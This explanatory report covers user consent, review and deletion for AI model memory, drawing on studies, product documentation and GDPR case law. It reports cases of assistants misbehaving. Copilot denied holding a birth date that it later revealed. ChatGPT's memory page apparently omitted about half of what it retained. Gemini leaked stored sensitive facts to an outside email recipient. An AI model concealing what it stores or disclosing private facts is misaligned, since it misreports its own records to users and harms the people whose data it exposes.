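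The strongest evidence that better notices won't help comes from an experiment, described by Solove, in which Omri Ben-Shahar and Adam Chilton gave people privacy notices of varying simplicity. Simplifying the notice had essentially no effect on how well people understood it, how much they were willing to disclose, or what rights they thought they had. A team led by Aleecia McDonald compared several formats, including a short standardised one, and found that people couldn't reliably understand companies' practices from any of them.

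Barocas and Nissenbaum describe a "transparency paradox" in which a simple notice omits details it needs to be accurate, but including those details would confuse even sophisticated users. False beliefs make this worse. In a Pew survey that Solove cites, 52% of people thought that a company with a privacy policy kept their information confidential, and someone who believes that has little reason to read even a short policy.

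These results are discouraging for a company that plans to rewrite its privacy policy in plainer English, but they are less relevant to a request to save one note. A policy has to cover everything a company might do with many kinds of data, whereas the recipe user can see the whole note and needs to learn only a few things about it. The agent experiment by Hossain and colleagues suggests that notices can work when the decision is small and concrete.

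The sceptics have a stronger argument about background synthesis. A user who says yes to "May we combine everything you tell us into a profile that we keep revising?" is giving permission for conclusions that don't exist yet, so they can't learn from examples or plain wording what those conclusions will be.

### What a company can do instead

The simplest improvement is to ask less often, and asking only about sensitive notes already removes most of the questions. Blanket permission for all sensitive topics would take only one question, but users would no longer know what they were agreeing to. Permission for one topic and one kind of use, such as using health notes to suggest recipes, seems a reasonable compromise.

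An example of a memory can explain the feature faster than a definition. The Axios reporter once asked ChatGPT for a vegetarian meal plan without lentils, and it has remembered the dislike ever since. This example makes it clear that memory outlasts the chat, but a harmless example makes the feature look harmless. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own* illustrates memory with sports teams, diets, travel plans, writing style and career goals. Those examples alone would give the recipe user no reason to think of the antidepressant. The best example for a consent request is the user's own note, with a situation in which the assistant would use it.

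People may also give a better answer after they have seen memory in use. The recipe user is guessing on the first day, but a month later, when the assistant has adjusted a recipe because of the note, they know what they agreed to. The company can then ask whether they still want it. It should ask only people who said yes, because repeatedly asking those who refused would be continuous prompting. The surprise in the Chen interviews suggests that some people would change their answer, though none of these studies tested a second request.

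These measures make consent more informed, but they don't solve the problem of unforeseeable uses. Barocas and Nissenbaum look to medicine for a solution. Before a patient sees a consent form for a risky trial, an ethics committee has already judged whether the risks are acceptable, so the patient's signature matters but isn't their only protection. In data protection, a click has often been enough to permit almost any use of a person's information.

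Solove wants the law to treat most privacy consent as "murky", a weak licence that courts and regulators can overrule. He proposes four duties for companies that rely on it, and each has a fairly natural application to memory:

| Duty | What it could mean for the antidepressant note |
|---|---|
| Obtain consent appropriately | Use equal buttons, and don't ask someone in the middle of a crisis |
| Avoid thwarting reasonable expectations | Don't bring up the note in a conversation about a job application |
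| Loyalty | Don't use the note to choose advertisements or to discourage the user from leaving |
| Avoid unreasonable risk | Delete the note when it has stopped being useful, and don't save the most dangerous details at all |

One objection to protective limits is that they are paternalistic. Some people would happily trade data for convenience, and a rule that stops them takes away a choice they understand. Solove accepts this, so he would limit what consent permits rather than abolish consent. A company can address the objection by making the protective limits defaults that users can change. Someone who wants the assistant to consider their medication in every conversation could choose to widen the note's scope, and other users wouldn't have to discover that their notes were unlimited by default.

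Deciding who sets the limits is harder. Ethics committees review other people's research, whereas an assistant company would be restricting its own product. Users have more reason to trust limits that a regulator or an outside auditor can check. A clear request can give users most of the protection they need for a single visible note, but they have to rely mainly on these limits when the company keeps rewriting a profile of them.

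### Can an assistant predict that a user would agree?

An assistant that knows someone well might be able to act without asking. People often do this for each other, as when one partner orders for the other in a restaurant. If the assistant can predict that the recipe user would say yes, asking could seem like a formality.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) offers some evidence on how well a model can predict when people want it to use personal information. Its 87 participants compared pairs of answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. The model had access to some of the participant's personal memories for one answer in each pair. When the researchers told the model to use memories where appropriate, people preferred the answer with memory 38.7% of the time and the one without it 41.9% of the time. When they told it to use memories whenever possible, those figures were 34.6%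 and 49.3%. A company therefore can't assume that people want an assistant to use the information it has about them.

The researchers then trained a system to predict these choices. It was right 72.8% of the time on clear preferences, compared with 59.6% for a general-purpose language model acting as judge. When ten of the participants repeated 75 comparisons three days later, they chose the same side in only 68% of them, and in 74% of those where they had originally felt strongly. The 72.8% and 74% figures come from different sets of comparisons, and both measure which answer people liked rather than what a company may keep, so they don't establish that predicting consent is nearly as reliable as asking for it. The researchers had also told participants to leave out sensitive information, so the results don't cover facts such as antidepressant use.

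Even if the accuracy carried over, more than one guess in four would be wrong, and the mistakes might lean toward using memory. The general-purpose judges picked the answer with memory substantially more often than the participants did. A company that used such a model to infer consent would probably save more than users wanted.

Predicting more accurately what users would agree to wouldn't remove the main objection, which is that consent, in Faden and Beauchamp's sense, is something a person does. A friend who is certain you would lend them your car still has no right to take it without asking while you are in the next room. Doctors do sometimes rely on what a patient would have wanted, but only when the patient can't answer, whereas the recipe user is looking at the screen and can be asked.

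Predicting consent is also circular. To predict whether someone would let it keep health information, the assistant would first have to build a profile of how they feel about their health, which it would not yet have permission to do.

Predictions are still useful for protecting people. If a user has turned down two notes about their mental health, the assistant can infer that they would refuse a third, and leave it unsaved. It can also use predictions to choose a good time to ask. If it wrongly predicts a refusal, the user may have to repeat something, but if it wrongly predicts agreement, they have a record they never wanted. An assistant should therefore act on a predicted refusal, but it should never treat predicted agreement as consent to anything sensitive.

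### Teenagers

None of these studies covers children. The closest evidence is from the Malki survey, where 18-to-24-year-olds were the least likely to remove sensitive details from what they typed. Their odds of doing so were about a fifth of those for people aged 25 to 34. That figure is weak evidence about 14-year-olds, but it gives no reason to expect that growing up with the technology makes people careful.

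As Solove notes, consent from children and from people in unequal relationships is treated more sceptically under the GDPR. A parent's permission may satisfy the law, but it doesn't help the teenager understand what the assistant keeps. It can also create a new risk, because a parent who reviews the saved notes might learn that their child is gay or has asked for help because of something happening at home.

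A sensible design would require consent from both the teenager and the parent. It would leave sensitive topics out of memory by default and delete ordinary notes sooner than it would an adult's. When the teenager reaches adulthood, the company should ask again about anything it still holds, because a 13-year-old can't reasonably decide what an assistant should know about them at 20.

### People in distress

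*Remembering Is Not Enough* (2026) cites studies in which users began to disclose personal worries to chatbots after gradually coming to trust them. General-purpose assistants can therefore collect very sensitive information even though nobody designed or tested them for long-term mental health support. Permission that someone gave in the first week, when they were asking about recipes, is weak evidence that they would want a record of a breakdown in the twentieth.

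If an assistant refuses to remember anything about a crisis, a bereaved user would have to explain the death again in every new chat, which could be painful. Some people would be relieved if the assistant already knew. It is better to wait for a calmer conversation, as the previous section suggested, and ask the user then whether the assistant should remember.

A note about a user's distress can also become harmful after they recover. *Remembering Is Not Enough* distinguishes between retaining information and responding appropriately as someone's needs change. For example, an assistant may accurately remember a user's bad month but wrongly treat them as fragile a year later. Notes about distress should therefore expire within weeks or months unless the user chooses to keep them.

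### What disabled users want from memory

Cautious rules about health information create a burden, much of which is likely to fall on disabled people. In *When Disability Disclosure Travels*, Taheri, Carrington and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 disabled adults in the United States about what they tell assistants. Seven welcomed memory because it saved them from repeatedly explaining their disability. The researchers regard memory as an accessibility feature for people who type slowly, not merely a convenience.

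Assistants with memory also brought up disability when it wasn't relevant. One participant, who uses a power wheelchair, had mentioned that caregivers prepare things in the morning. After that, whenever the assistant suggested drinking water, it added a reminder to have the caregivers loosen the bottle cap, even when no caregiver was there. Another participant's trip planner kept recommending the same wheelchair taxi company. A third, who does research for clients, found that the assistant had mistaken a client's details for the participant's own.

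When asked what they told assistants, six of the 12 people first described an instruction rather than a diagnosis. They would mention using a screen reader, for example, or ask for outings that work with a wheelchair. This suggests that assistants could make consent requests less intrusive by saving the need and leaving out the condition. "Describe images in words" is enough for many purposes, and it reveals less than a medical label.

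The interviews are also evidence against asking too often. Eight participants discussed a control on each message that sets whether the assistant remembers it, and four declined it. One explained, "I don't really notice when AI does save stuff to memory", so they wouldn't notice when it didn't. Another objected that nobody can say in advance when a fact will be relevant. Participants were more interested in which conversations a note could appear in, who could see it and how long it would last.

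If an assistant must ask before every sensitive save, a blind user who mentions a screen reader in ten different ways could face ten questions, which is too many. One standing permission to save access needs, with a visible list of what has been saved, would suit this user better. The assistant would still ask before saving a newly mentioned diagnosis.

The interviews covered a small group, most of them experienced with technology. One participant, who is blind and discloses very little, pointed out that caution is easier with a sighted spouse and a paid visual interpreter. People without such help may agree to share information because they have no other way to get a document read. Taheri and colleagues cite a survey by the American Foundation for the Blind in which 60% of respondents would prefer an AI reader to a human for sensitive documents if the tool neither saved nor shared the images.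 Only 17% of disabled respondents would prefer the AI reader if a technology company received the images. An assistant that offers help only to people who accept memory would pressure those who have no other help into accepting it.

### A consent dialogue for a first-time user

The dialogue below is for the recipe user's first sensitive note. It goes further than the fair notice above because it assumes that ExampleCo can restrict a note to one topic and has decided not to use such notes for advertising or training. The interface shows this fixed text under the finished recipes, and if the user closes the box, nothing is saved.

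| Text on the screen | Reason for the line |
|---|---|
| "Your recipes are ready. Your answer here won't change them." | The user can refuse without losing anything, and needs to know that before reading on. |
| "Save a health note, so you don't have to repeat it in new chats?" | "New chats" corrects the belief that memory ends with the window, and "health" tells the user what kind of information is involved. |
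| "User takes an antidepressant" *(Edit)* | The user agrees to these exact words, and can replace them with a need such as "Avoid grapefruit". |
| "For example, if you ask for soup recipes in six months, the assistant will take this into account." | One example shows both the benefit and how long the note can last. |
| "It will use the note only for food, not for work or other topics." | This limit protects people who don't think about where else the information could appear. |
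| "Anyone who can open your account can read it." | For someone who shares a device, this may decide the matter. |
| "ExampleCo won't use it for ads or to train AI models." | Some users believe that memories go into the training data, and others would object to the advertising. |
| "ExampleCo will delete it after a year. You can delete it sooner under Settings, Memory." | The user learns how to withdraw before agreeing, and the note expires even if they forget about it. |
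| **Yes, save this health information** / **No, don't save it** | Two equal buttons ask for a deliberate answer and repeat what it concerns. |
| *Stop asking about health* | A user who never wants such notes can refuse once, and the assistant then saves none. |

After a user answers "Yes", the interface waits for the system to confirm the save, then displays "Saved" with an undo button. After a "No", it displays "Not saved. This chat stays in your history until you delete it." Without the second sentence, some users would think that refusing the note had also erased the conversation. The interface doesn't show an "Are you sure?" prompt after a "No", because it wouldn't show one after a "Yes".

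A final message appears the first time the note changes an answer: "This recipe takes a saved health note into account. Keep the note?" The buttons are "Keep", "Delete" and "Show note". By now the user knows from experience what they agreed to. The message doesn't name the drug, because someone else may be looking at the screen.

The text is long for a pop-up, and many people may skip it. That is a good reason to reserve it for sensitive notes and to put the note near the top, where even a hurried reader is likely to see it. If ExampleCo has to shorten the text, it should keep the note, the example, the warning about who can read the note, and the buttons. The promises about work, advertising and training can go behind a link, because a user who misses them is no worse off.

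That is true only as long as ExampleCo keeps those promises. If its assistant can't confine a note to food, the line about other topics has to change to "It may use the note in any conversation, including ones about work" and stay on the first screen. The company should then expect fewer people to agree.

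## Letting users review, correct and delete

In the consent dialogue above, ExampleCo promises that the user can delete the antidepressant note under Settings, Memory. It can keep that promise only if the user can find the note, see which conversation it came from, correct it if it is wrong, and remove it from everywhere the assistant might read it again. A deletion that misses one copy may not last, because an assistant that creates memories from old chats could write the same note again.

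### What ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini let users do

ChatGPT's memory summary and Sources list can both be incomplete, so a user who doesn't see the antidepressant mentioned in either can't conclude that ChatGPT no longer stores that information.

OpenAI explains that the "Don't mention this again" button makes ChatGPT refer to the information less but leaves the original chat, file or email in place. Users could easily mistake this for deletion. "Delete and turn off memory" erases what the summary shows but keeps past chats, and ChatGPT may create new memories from them if the user turns memory back on. OpenAI also tells users to delete single items from the summary, but the only controls it lists for them are a correction and "Don't mention this again".

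Deleting a chat doesn't necessarily delete a saved memory that came from it. Anthropic says Claude's memories outlast the conversations that produced them, so users have to delete the memories separately.

Claude's memories are easier to inspect. Anthropic says the settings list everything Claude remembers, sorted into topics that users can open, edit or delete. Users can also tell Claude in a chat to change or forget something, and the change takes effect from the next conversation. Claude links to old chats that it finds through search, but Anthropic doesn't describe any link from a topic to the chat it came from.

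Users who turn off Claude's memory can choose between pausing and resetting it. Pausing keeps the existing memories without using them, and conversations held during the pause never enter memory. Resetting permanently deletes everything, including the separate memories for projects. On workplace accounts, members can't view or delete their entries while the organisation's owner has memory turned off, and Claude can use those entries again if the owner turns it back on.

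Google launched a memory summary for Gemini in November 2026. *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary* (Keverenge, 2026) describes a page that sorts details into categories such as relationships, work and interests. Users can edit or remove these details and see a history of changes. Google officially offers the page only to adult subscribers in the United States, though Keverenge could open it elsewhere in a browser with a free account.

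The summary works only if both Memory and a setting called Keep activity are on. According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), Keep activity also allows Google to use chats to train its models, with help from human reviewers. Users who turned it off to protect their privacy therefore lose the page that shows what information Gemini has about them.

Ellis (2026), in *How to see and delete what Gemini knows about you*, tested deletion by asking Gemini to remove from its summary the fact that she had two cats. Gemini could no longer report how many cats she had, but it could still report that she had changed something about cats. That detail is harmless, but a record such as "The user removed a detail about an antidepressant" would reveal most of what the user wanted to hide. A change history that keeps the deleted text carries the same risk.

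| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the record | A summary that may omit details | A list of topics | A summary by category, officially for US subscribers |
| Seeing where it came from | Sources under some replies | Links to chats found through search | A label under some replies |
| Correcting it | Type a correction | Edit the topic | Edit the summary or type an instruction |
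| Deleting the original chat | May leave a saved memory | Leaves the memories | Stops Gemini using that chat to personalise replies |

Gemini shows the label "Your saved info" when a reply has used something the user asked Gemini to save. Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* warns that Gemini may sometimes display the label incorrectly.

### Removing the antidepressant from ChatGPT

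Suppose that three months have passed since the recipe user mentioned the antidepressant to ChatGPT. The user has since uploaded a list of medications, which ChatGPT saved to the Library, and connected a Gmail account containing emails from a pharmacy. OpenAI tells users to clear the summary, the saved memories, the chats, the Library and the connected apps. In practice, that means the user must:

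1. Copy the recipes somewhere else, because the chat that contains them has to go.
2. Delete that chat.
3. Search the other chats, including archived ones, and delete any that mention the drug.
4. Delete the medication list from the Library.
5. Disconnect Gmail or delete the pharmacy's emails.
6. Open the older list of saved memories, if the account has one, and delete the note.
7. Remove the line about the antidepressant from the memory summary.
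8. Check again some days later, because deletions can take time to spread.

The user has to take eight steps to remove information that ChatGPT saved without any action from them. The order probably matters, since ChatGPT could rebuild the summary from a chat that the user hasn't deleted yet. After all eight steps, OpenAI may still keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days for safety and debugging.

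Someone with no files or connected apps could skip two steps, but only if they knew to look in those places to begin with. To remove one sentence, the user also has to either lose a week of recipes or save them first.

Claude doesn't store health topics by default, so in most cases the user would only have to delete the chat. In Gemini, the user would have to edit the summary, delete the chat and deal with any connected apps. Google warns that Gemini may take days to reflect a change such as a deleted email. If a human reviewer has already seen the chat, Google keeps a copy for up to three years, disconnected from the user's account, and the user can't delete it.

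A better design would let the user type "forget my antidepressant" and then list every place the system found it, with one button to remove it from all. It would delete the sentence from the recipe chat and leave the recipes. The search would miss some mentions, such as a brand name it didn't recognise, so the confirmation should read "Removed from these five places" rather than "Forgotten".

### What five assistants stored beyond what users could see

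These instructions describe how the companies intend their products to work. *FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026) checked what five assistants did in practice: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot and the companion chatbot Replika. The researchers invented two people and gave each about 83 personal facts, including health problems, debts and family conflicts. They chose unusual details that an assistant was unlikely to guess.

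In June and July 2026, the researchers used free accounts to chat as these people. In one version, the facts came up during ordinary tasks, and nobody asked the assistant to remember anything. The researchers then deleted the chat history but left the stored memory in place. To look for each fact, they read the memory page if there was one, asked what the assistant remembered about them, and asked about every fact individually ("Do you remember my…?"). A language model scored the answers, and its scores matched human labels 99% of the time in a sample of 500.

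The table gives the results for these ordinary chats. The last two columns show what share of answers to the individual questions revealed the right fact, before and after the researchers also deleted the stored memory. Two of Replika's figures, 49 and 26%, are calculated from the published averages.

| Assistant | Facts found in any of the three ways | Facts on the memory page | Revealed with memory kept | Revealed after full deletion |
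|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 67 | 33 | 35.0% | 26.7% |
| Replika | 49 | 32 | about 26% | 13.4% |
| Copilot | 33 | 0 | 24.8% | 23.8% |
| Gemini | 28 | 0 | 10.3% | 0.0% |
| Claude | 26 | 21 | 10.1% | 0.6% |

Jarin and colleagues report that asking individual questions uncovered, on average, 21 percentage points more of the facts than the memory pages showed. The gap was larger for ChatGPT users, whose memory page showed only about half of what the researchers could find. The missing facts included drug use.

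For Claude, the individual questions and the memory page each turned up 21 facts, so the reported gap is zero. But the total was 26, so each method missed some facts that another found.

Asking the assistant what it remembers is not a reliable substitute for a complete list. When the researchers asked Claude that general question, it mentioned only five facts. Copilot denied having a birth date that it later revealed when asked indirectly.

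The deletion results are harder to interpret because Jarin and colleagues waited 48 hours before testing, while OpenAI allows itself up to 30 days to delete what ChatGPT remembered from past chats after a user turns that feature off. Some of the remaining facts may have been deleted later. Slow deletion could also explain part of the apparently hidden memory, if the assistants were still reading chats that the researchers had deleted. Repeating the test after 31 days would help settle this.

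Copilot's results were also inconsistent. Full deletion made almost no difference after the ordinary chats, but in another version of the experiment it cut the share of revealing answers from 33.3% to 1.9%. This looks more like an unreliable deletion process than a permanent secret store. But a delay of several days still fails a user who has just deleted a note because a partner is about to borrow the laptop.

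In that other version, the text was pasted from emails or documents and happened to contain words such as "remember". Copilot stored 65% of the facts instead of 40%, and Claude stored 47% instead of 31%. A user who pastes in an email and asks for a summary has no reason to check the memory page afterwards.

Deleting a stored fact also doesn't remove it from messages the assistant has already sent. In a separate test, the researchers gave Gemini access to email and used prompts designed to draw out stored facts. Gemini revealed 59 of these facts at least once in emails to an outside recipient, including a family estrangement and treatment after a miscarriage.

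The audit covered two invented people, and the products have changed since. Gemini's score of zero for visible facts predates the new summary, and Anthropic has introduced a new version of Claude's memory. The exact numbers are therefore dated, but they are still a good reason to test a memory page against what the assistant can recall.

### Setting rules in advance or cleaning up afterwards

Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *What should AI forget?*, asked people to describe occasions when they had told an assistant something and later wanted it forgotten. They collected 179 incidents from 146 people and sorted them into 15 kinds of information:

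- **Identity and beliefs:** identifying details, cultural and ethnic background, and ideological beliefs
- **Health and sexuality:** health, and intimate bodily or sexual information
- **Money, law and work:** finances, legal proceedings, and career-sensitive information
- **Relationships:** romantic relationships, family, and risky relationships with other people
- **Feelings and experiences:** emotional vulnerability, negative self-image, traumatic events, and stigmatised activities

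Many of these fall outside the GDPR's special categories. Context also matters. Someone may be happy for an assistant to remember that they work in technology, but not that they are looking for another job. The study recruited only people who had already wanted an assistant to forget something, so it doesn't show how common such regrets are.

Xu and colleagues then built FENCE, a prototype that protects all 15 kinds by default and lets users change which ones are protected. When a language model detects a protected kind, FENCE keeps the whole conversation out of memory and shows a banner explaining why. By default, it also deletes the conversation after 24 hours, but users can keep it in their history or let it enter memory.

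Fifteen people tried FENCE and a version with only the usual controls for cleaning up afterwards. In each version, they sent a message based on something they had once regretted sharing. The researchers then told them to assume they didn't want the assistant to keep it.

| Median rating | Clean-up afterwards | Rules in advance | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding what the system remembers and why | 3.5 | 4.5 | Yes |
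| Usability | 5.75 | 6.25 | Yes |
| Trust | 3 | 4 | Yes |
| Mental effort (lower is better) | 4 | 3 | No |

In the version with only the usual controls, three of the 15 people found the memory page without help. Seven asked the assistant in the chat to forget the information, and two deleted the conversation. One person who deleted both the memory and the conversation still wasn't sure the information was gone.

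A study this small can show that a problem exists and suggest reasons for it, but it can't measure how common the problem is. Even if the 15 participants had been a random sample of users, three successes would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 4% to 48%. They were also using an unfamiliar prototype through a researcher's shared screen, and might have found the page more easily in a product they used every day. On the other hand, all of them had wanted an assistant to forget something before, and the researchers had just told them that there was something to deal with, a prompt that ordinary users don't get.

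The ratings can't show that the rules themselves caused the improvement, because FENCE came with an introduction explaining how memory worked, which could account for much of the better understanding. The ratings also measured how people felt after a single session, so they can't show whether the rules protected users by keeping the information out of memory over months of use.

Participants noticed that a rule excluding whole conversations works badly for a months-long chat that contains one sensitive remark. One participant wanted the assistant to remember a fictional character's traumatic past, which a filter would flag as if it were the user's own.

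In a test on 1,300 messages, the model that FENCE used missed about 18% of the labels that human reviewers had assigned, and about a third of the labels it assigned were wrong. Gemini 3.8 Flash, a stronger model, missed fewer than 6%, but about a third of its labels were also wrong. Even with rules set in advance, users therefore still need a way to review what the filter let through and restore what it wrongly kept out.

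In the recipe case, FENCE would keep the antidepressant out of memory, but it would also exclude the user's dislike of lentils if both came up in the same chat. Excluding only the sensitive detail would work better. Claude's setting for sensitive topics is a simpler rule of the same kind, with one switch instead of FENCE's 15.

### Rights of access, correction and erasure

In the EU, users can demand more than the settings offer. Article 15 of the GDPR entitles them to a copy of their personal data and an explanation of why the company uses it, who receives it and how long the company will keep it. If the company got the data from someone else, it must also tell them what it knows about the source. The company normally has one month to respond and can take two more months for complex requests.

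A memory summary that leaves out details doesn't satisfy a user's right to a copy of their data. In *CRIF* (C-487/21, May 2023), a credit agency had sent a man a summary of the data it held about him. The Court of Justice held that a copy must be a faithful and intelligible reproduction of all the data. OpenAI can still offer a short overview for everyday use, but it should also give the omitted details to any user who makes a formal request. Anthropic says Claude's data exports include all memory data.

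The right also covers inferences. In *Nowak* (C-434/16, December 2017), the Court held that an examiner's comments on a candidate's exam were the candidate's personal data. Opinions and assessments count if they relate to a person, so an assistant's note "User is managing depression" is personal data even though the user never typed it.

Under Article 16, users can have inaccurate data corrected. This is simple if the entry says depression but the drug is for migraines. It is harder if the entry reads "User may be depressed", because the company could reply that this accurately records a guess. But the assistant will use the entry to decide how to behave toward the user, so an unfounded guess can do as much harm as a false statement. The safest response is to delete the guess, or at least to let the user replace it with their own description.

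How users can get data erased under Article 17 depends on the company's legal basis. If the company relies on consent, the user can withdraw it, and the company must erase the data unless it has another legal ground. If it relies on legitimate interests, the user can object under Article 21, and the company must show compelling grounds for keeping the data. If it never had a valid basis, as with a health note saved without explicit consent, it must erase the data whether or not the user objects. In some cases the company can still keep data, such as when it needs the data to defend a legal claim.

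Users can struggle to tell which route applies. Google says that in the EU and the UK it relies on consent for Gemini's Memory feature. In the same notice, it cites legitimate interests for using past conversations to give more relevant answers, a purpose that sounds very similar. Users shouldn't have to work out which route applies, and they don't need to if there is a delete button that works.

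Jarin and colleagues want regulators to require "functional deletion", meaning that the assistant can no longer retrieve the information or use it in answers or actions. Outsiders can test for this, but a company could pass the test by blocking the model's access to a note while keeping it in a database, and Article 17 requires the company to erase the data. Regulators therefore need to inspect storage as well as test the assistant's behaviour.

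These rights also belong to people users mention. The ex-husband whose job loss ended up in a woman's saved notes can ask the company for the data it holds about him. But he is unlikely to know that the note exists, and the company may be unable to tell which of many men with the same name the note describes. Article 11 relieves a company of most of these duties if it can show that it can't identify the person, unless he supplies information that identifies him.

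Answering him could also harm her. Even confirming that a note exists might reveal to a controlling ex-husband that she has been seeking advice about him. Under Article 15(4), the right to a copy must not adversely affect other people's rights and freedoms, so the company would have to weigh his request against her privacy. It shouldn't make her chats searchable by name just to serve such requests, since that would be a much greater intrusion. The company can avoid this conflict by not saving such notes.

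### Can good controls excuse a quiet default?

A company might argue that if users can see, correct and delete every memory, it doesn't need to interrupt them when the assistant saves one. This argument has some merit, because people stop paying attention to frequent notices and most memories are harmless. For a memory like "User likes short recipes", a list that users can check at any time is enough, and it respects their choices without asking them to make dozens of decisions in advance.

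But controls protect only users who suspect there is something to find. Suppose, for illustration, that half of the people with an unwanted note suspect it exists. If a fifth of those people find the memory page, as in the FENCE study, and the page shows half of what the assistant has stored, as in the ChatGPT audit, only about 5% of people with an unwanted note would see it (0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5). This is only a rough guide because the figures come from different studies and small samples.

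The company could improve these controls by making the memory page complete and easy to find. It could also make "forget that" work reliably in the chat, which would help the seven people who tried this in the FENCE study. With perfect controls, everyone who suspected something would find the note. The other half would still do nothing, because they would need a notice to know there was something to delete.

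Controls also come too late for some notes. By the time a user finds a note about their antidepressant, it may already have come up during a job application. In the EU, the company would also have needed the user's explicit consent before saving it.

Notices do little to protect users without working controls. Someone may learn that the assistant saved a diagnosis, for example, but need eight steps to delete it. Companies therefore need both notices and working controls for anything sensitive. For everyday preferences, saving quietly by default is defensible, provided that users have been clearly told at least once that the assistant saves things and can find a complete list of what it has saved.

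## Testing whether a disclosure works

The people who write a disclosure can't tell whether it works by rereading it, because they already know what the assistant saves. Companies usually know what share of users click "Accept" and what share turn memory off, but neither figure is enough to tell whether the disclosure works.

### Why click and opt-out rates are poor evidence

A company can't tell how many users object to memory just from how many turn it off. If 3% turn it off, it could be that 4% object and three-quarters of them acted. It could also be that 60% object and only one in twenty acted, because the others didn't know about memory, couldn't find the switch or never got round to it.

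Clicking "Accept" does not show that someone has understood a disclosure. In *Demonstrably Informed Consent in Privacy Policy Flows*, Ma, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) asked 293 parents to imagine that their child wanted to use a learning app. Each parent read the app's privacy policy in one of six designs, took a six-question quiz and decided whether to consent. In the three designs that let parents consent whatever their score, 107 of the 110 who got fewer than five answers right consented, as did 31 of the 32 who got five or six right. Parents may have agreed more readily because the request was imaginary.

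People's own reports are an unreliable measure of whether they understood a disclosure. In the exit survey, 85.4% agreed that they understood the terms, but only about a third passed the quiz, even counting the second attempts that some designs allowed.

### Four better measures

Habib and Cranor's *Evaluating the Usability of Privacy Choice Mechanisms* divides usability into seven aspects, including awareness, comprehension, and ability and effort. The first three measures below correspond to these three. The fourth comes from *Guidelines on transparency under Regulation 2016/679* (2017), in which the Article 29 Working Party, the group of European regulators that preceded the EDPB, states that people should not be "taken by surprise at a later point" by how a company has used their data.

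| Measure | Definition | How to collect it |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | The share of people who can say, after an ordinary task, that the assistant saved something | Give people a task that triggers the notice, then ask what they saw |
| Comprehension of consequences | The share who can predict what a saved note will and won't do | Ask about specific situations |
| Ability to carry out a choice | The share who get the result they wanted | Give people a goal, then check the system's records |
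| Surprise | The share who find something unexpected and unwelcome in their own stored record | Show people the full record after weeks of use |

To test ability, researchers can borrow a method from Xu and colleagues, who gave participants a fictional account history and asked them to imagine it was theirs. The instruction might be "You no longer want the assistant to know about the antidepressant." It shouldn't mention memory or settings, because those words would reveal where to look. Afterwards, the researchers check every place that held the information and ask the participant whether they think it is gone. The worst result is a participant who wrongly believes it is gone, because they will stop looking.

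Other participants should get the opposite goal, such as making sure the assistant remembers a nut allergy. If nearly everyone can turn memory on and few can turn it off, the design favours the company. Cranor (2022), in *Informing the design of cookie consent interfaces with research*, also wants people to be able to change a decision later, so the test should include reversing a choice.

In the surprise test, people write down what they expect the record to contain, then open it and mark each entry as expected or unexpected, and as welcome or unwelcome. An entry such as "User likes short recipes" might be unexpected but not unwelcome. The interviews by Chen and colleagues suggest that many people would find an entry that bothered them.

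A low surprise score can also mislead, because someone who assumes the assistant records everything will never be surprised. The written predictions help identify such people, since they will predict entries that aren't in the record. Participants can do the marking in private and share only the totals, so the researchers never read the record.

### A noticing test for the recipe user

People look harder for privacy notices when they know that a study is about privacy. *Okay, whatever* (Habib, Li and colleagues, 2022) therefore gave participants a shopping task in a mock online shop, showed them one of 12 cookie notices and surveyed them afterwards.

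A company could ask participants to use its AI assistant to plan a week of dinners for a person described on a card as taking an antidepressant. Participants then wouldn't have to reveal their own medication, though they may pay less attention to a stranger's privacy than to their own. Half of them, chosen at random, would see "Saved for future chats" under the recipes, and the other half would see it above the message box.

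Afterwards, the researchers ask what participants noticed apart from the recipes, and then whether the assistant saved anything. Only people who can say that it saved something about the medication count as having noticed. A final question asks which of several notices they saw, including one that never appeared. If 12% say they saw that one, some of the claims to have seen the real notices are probably guesses too.

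Suppose that 30% notice the label under the recipes and the company hopes that the new position will raise this to 45%. The number of people needed in each group is

n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ is 0.30, p₂ is 0.45 and p̄ is their average, 0.375. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so that if the positions were equally noticeable, the test would wrongly report a difference one time in twenty. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so that the test would detect a real rise of this size four times out of five. The two terms in the square brackets come to 1.342 and 0.568. Their sum squared is about 3.65, and dividing by 0.15² gives just over 162, so the company needs 163 people in each group, or 326 altogether.

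Detecting smaller improvements requires far more people, nearly 1,400 in each group for a rise from 30% to 35%. Even a large difference can be inconclusive when groups are small. In the study by Ma and colleagues, which had 46 to 55 parents per design, 41.7% passed the quiz at the first attempt after an illustrated recap and 17.4% after plain text, but this difference was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

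A statistically significant rise to 45% would still leave most people unaware of the note. That might be acceptable for a preference about soup, but it is another reason to save nothing about the antidepressant until the user answers.

### Comprehension questions and a pass mark

Good questions describe a situation, because people can often answer questions about wording by matching phrases. *Scrollytelling as an Alternative Format for Privacy Policies* (2026) used eight true-or-false statements about the policies of OpenAI or TikTok. Some required people to infer an answer, such as whether law enforcement could access all of a user's data. In *The Challenges and Impact of Privacy Policy Comprehension* (2020), participants filled in a table of who could see, use or sell their data, and the researchers scored how well their answers matched the real policy.

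The questions below test the consent dialogue for the recipe user. Each has three answers plus "I don't know". For most, the three are "yes", "no" and "only if I mention the drug again".

| Question | Correct answer | Essential? |
|---|---|---|
| You open a new chat in a month and ask for soup recipes. Could the assistant take the antidepressant into account? | Yes | Yes |
| A relative uses your laptop while you are signed in. Could they read the note? | Yes | Yes |
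| You change your mind next week. What would remove the note: deleting this chat, deleting it under Settings, or signing out? | Deleting it under Settings | Yes |
| You ask for help with a job application. Could the assistant use the note? | No | No |
| Could ExampleCo use the note to choose advertisements? | No | No |
| You answer "No". Do you still get the recipes? | Yes | No |

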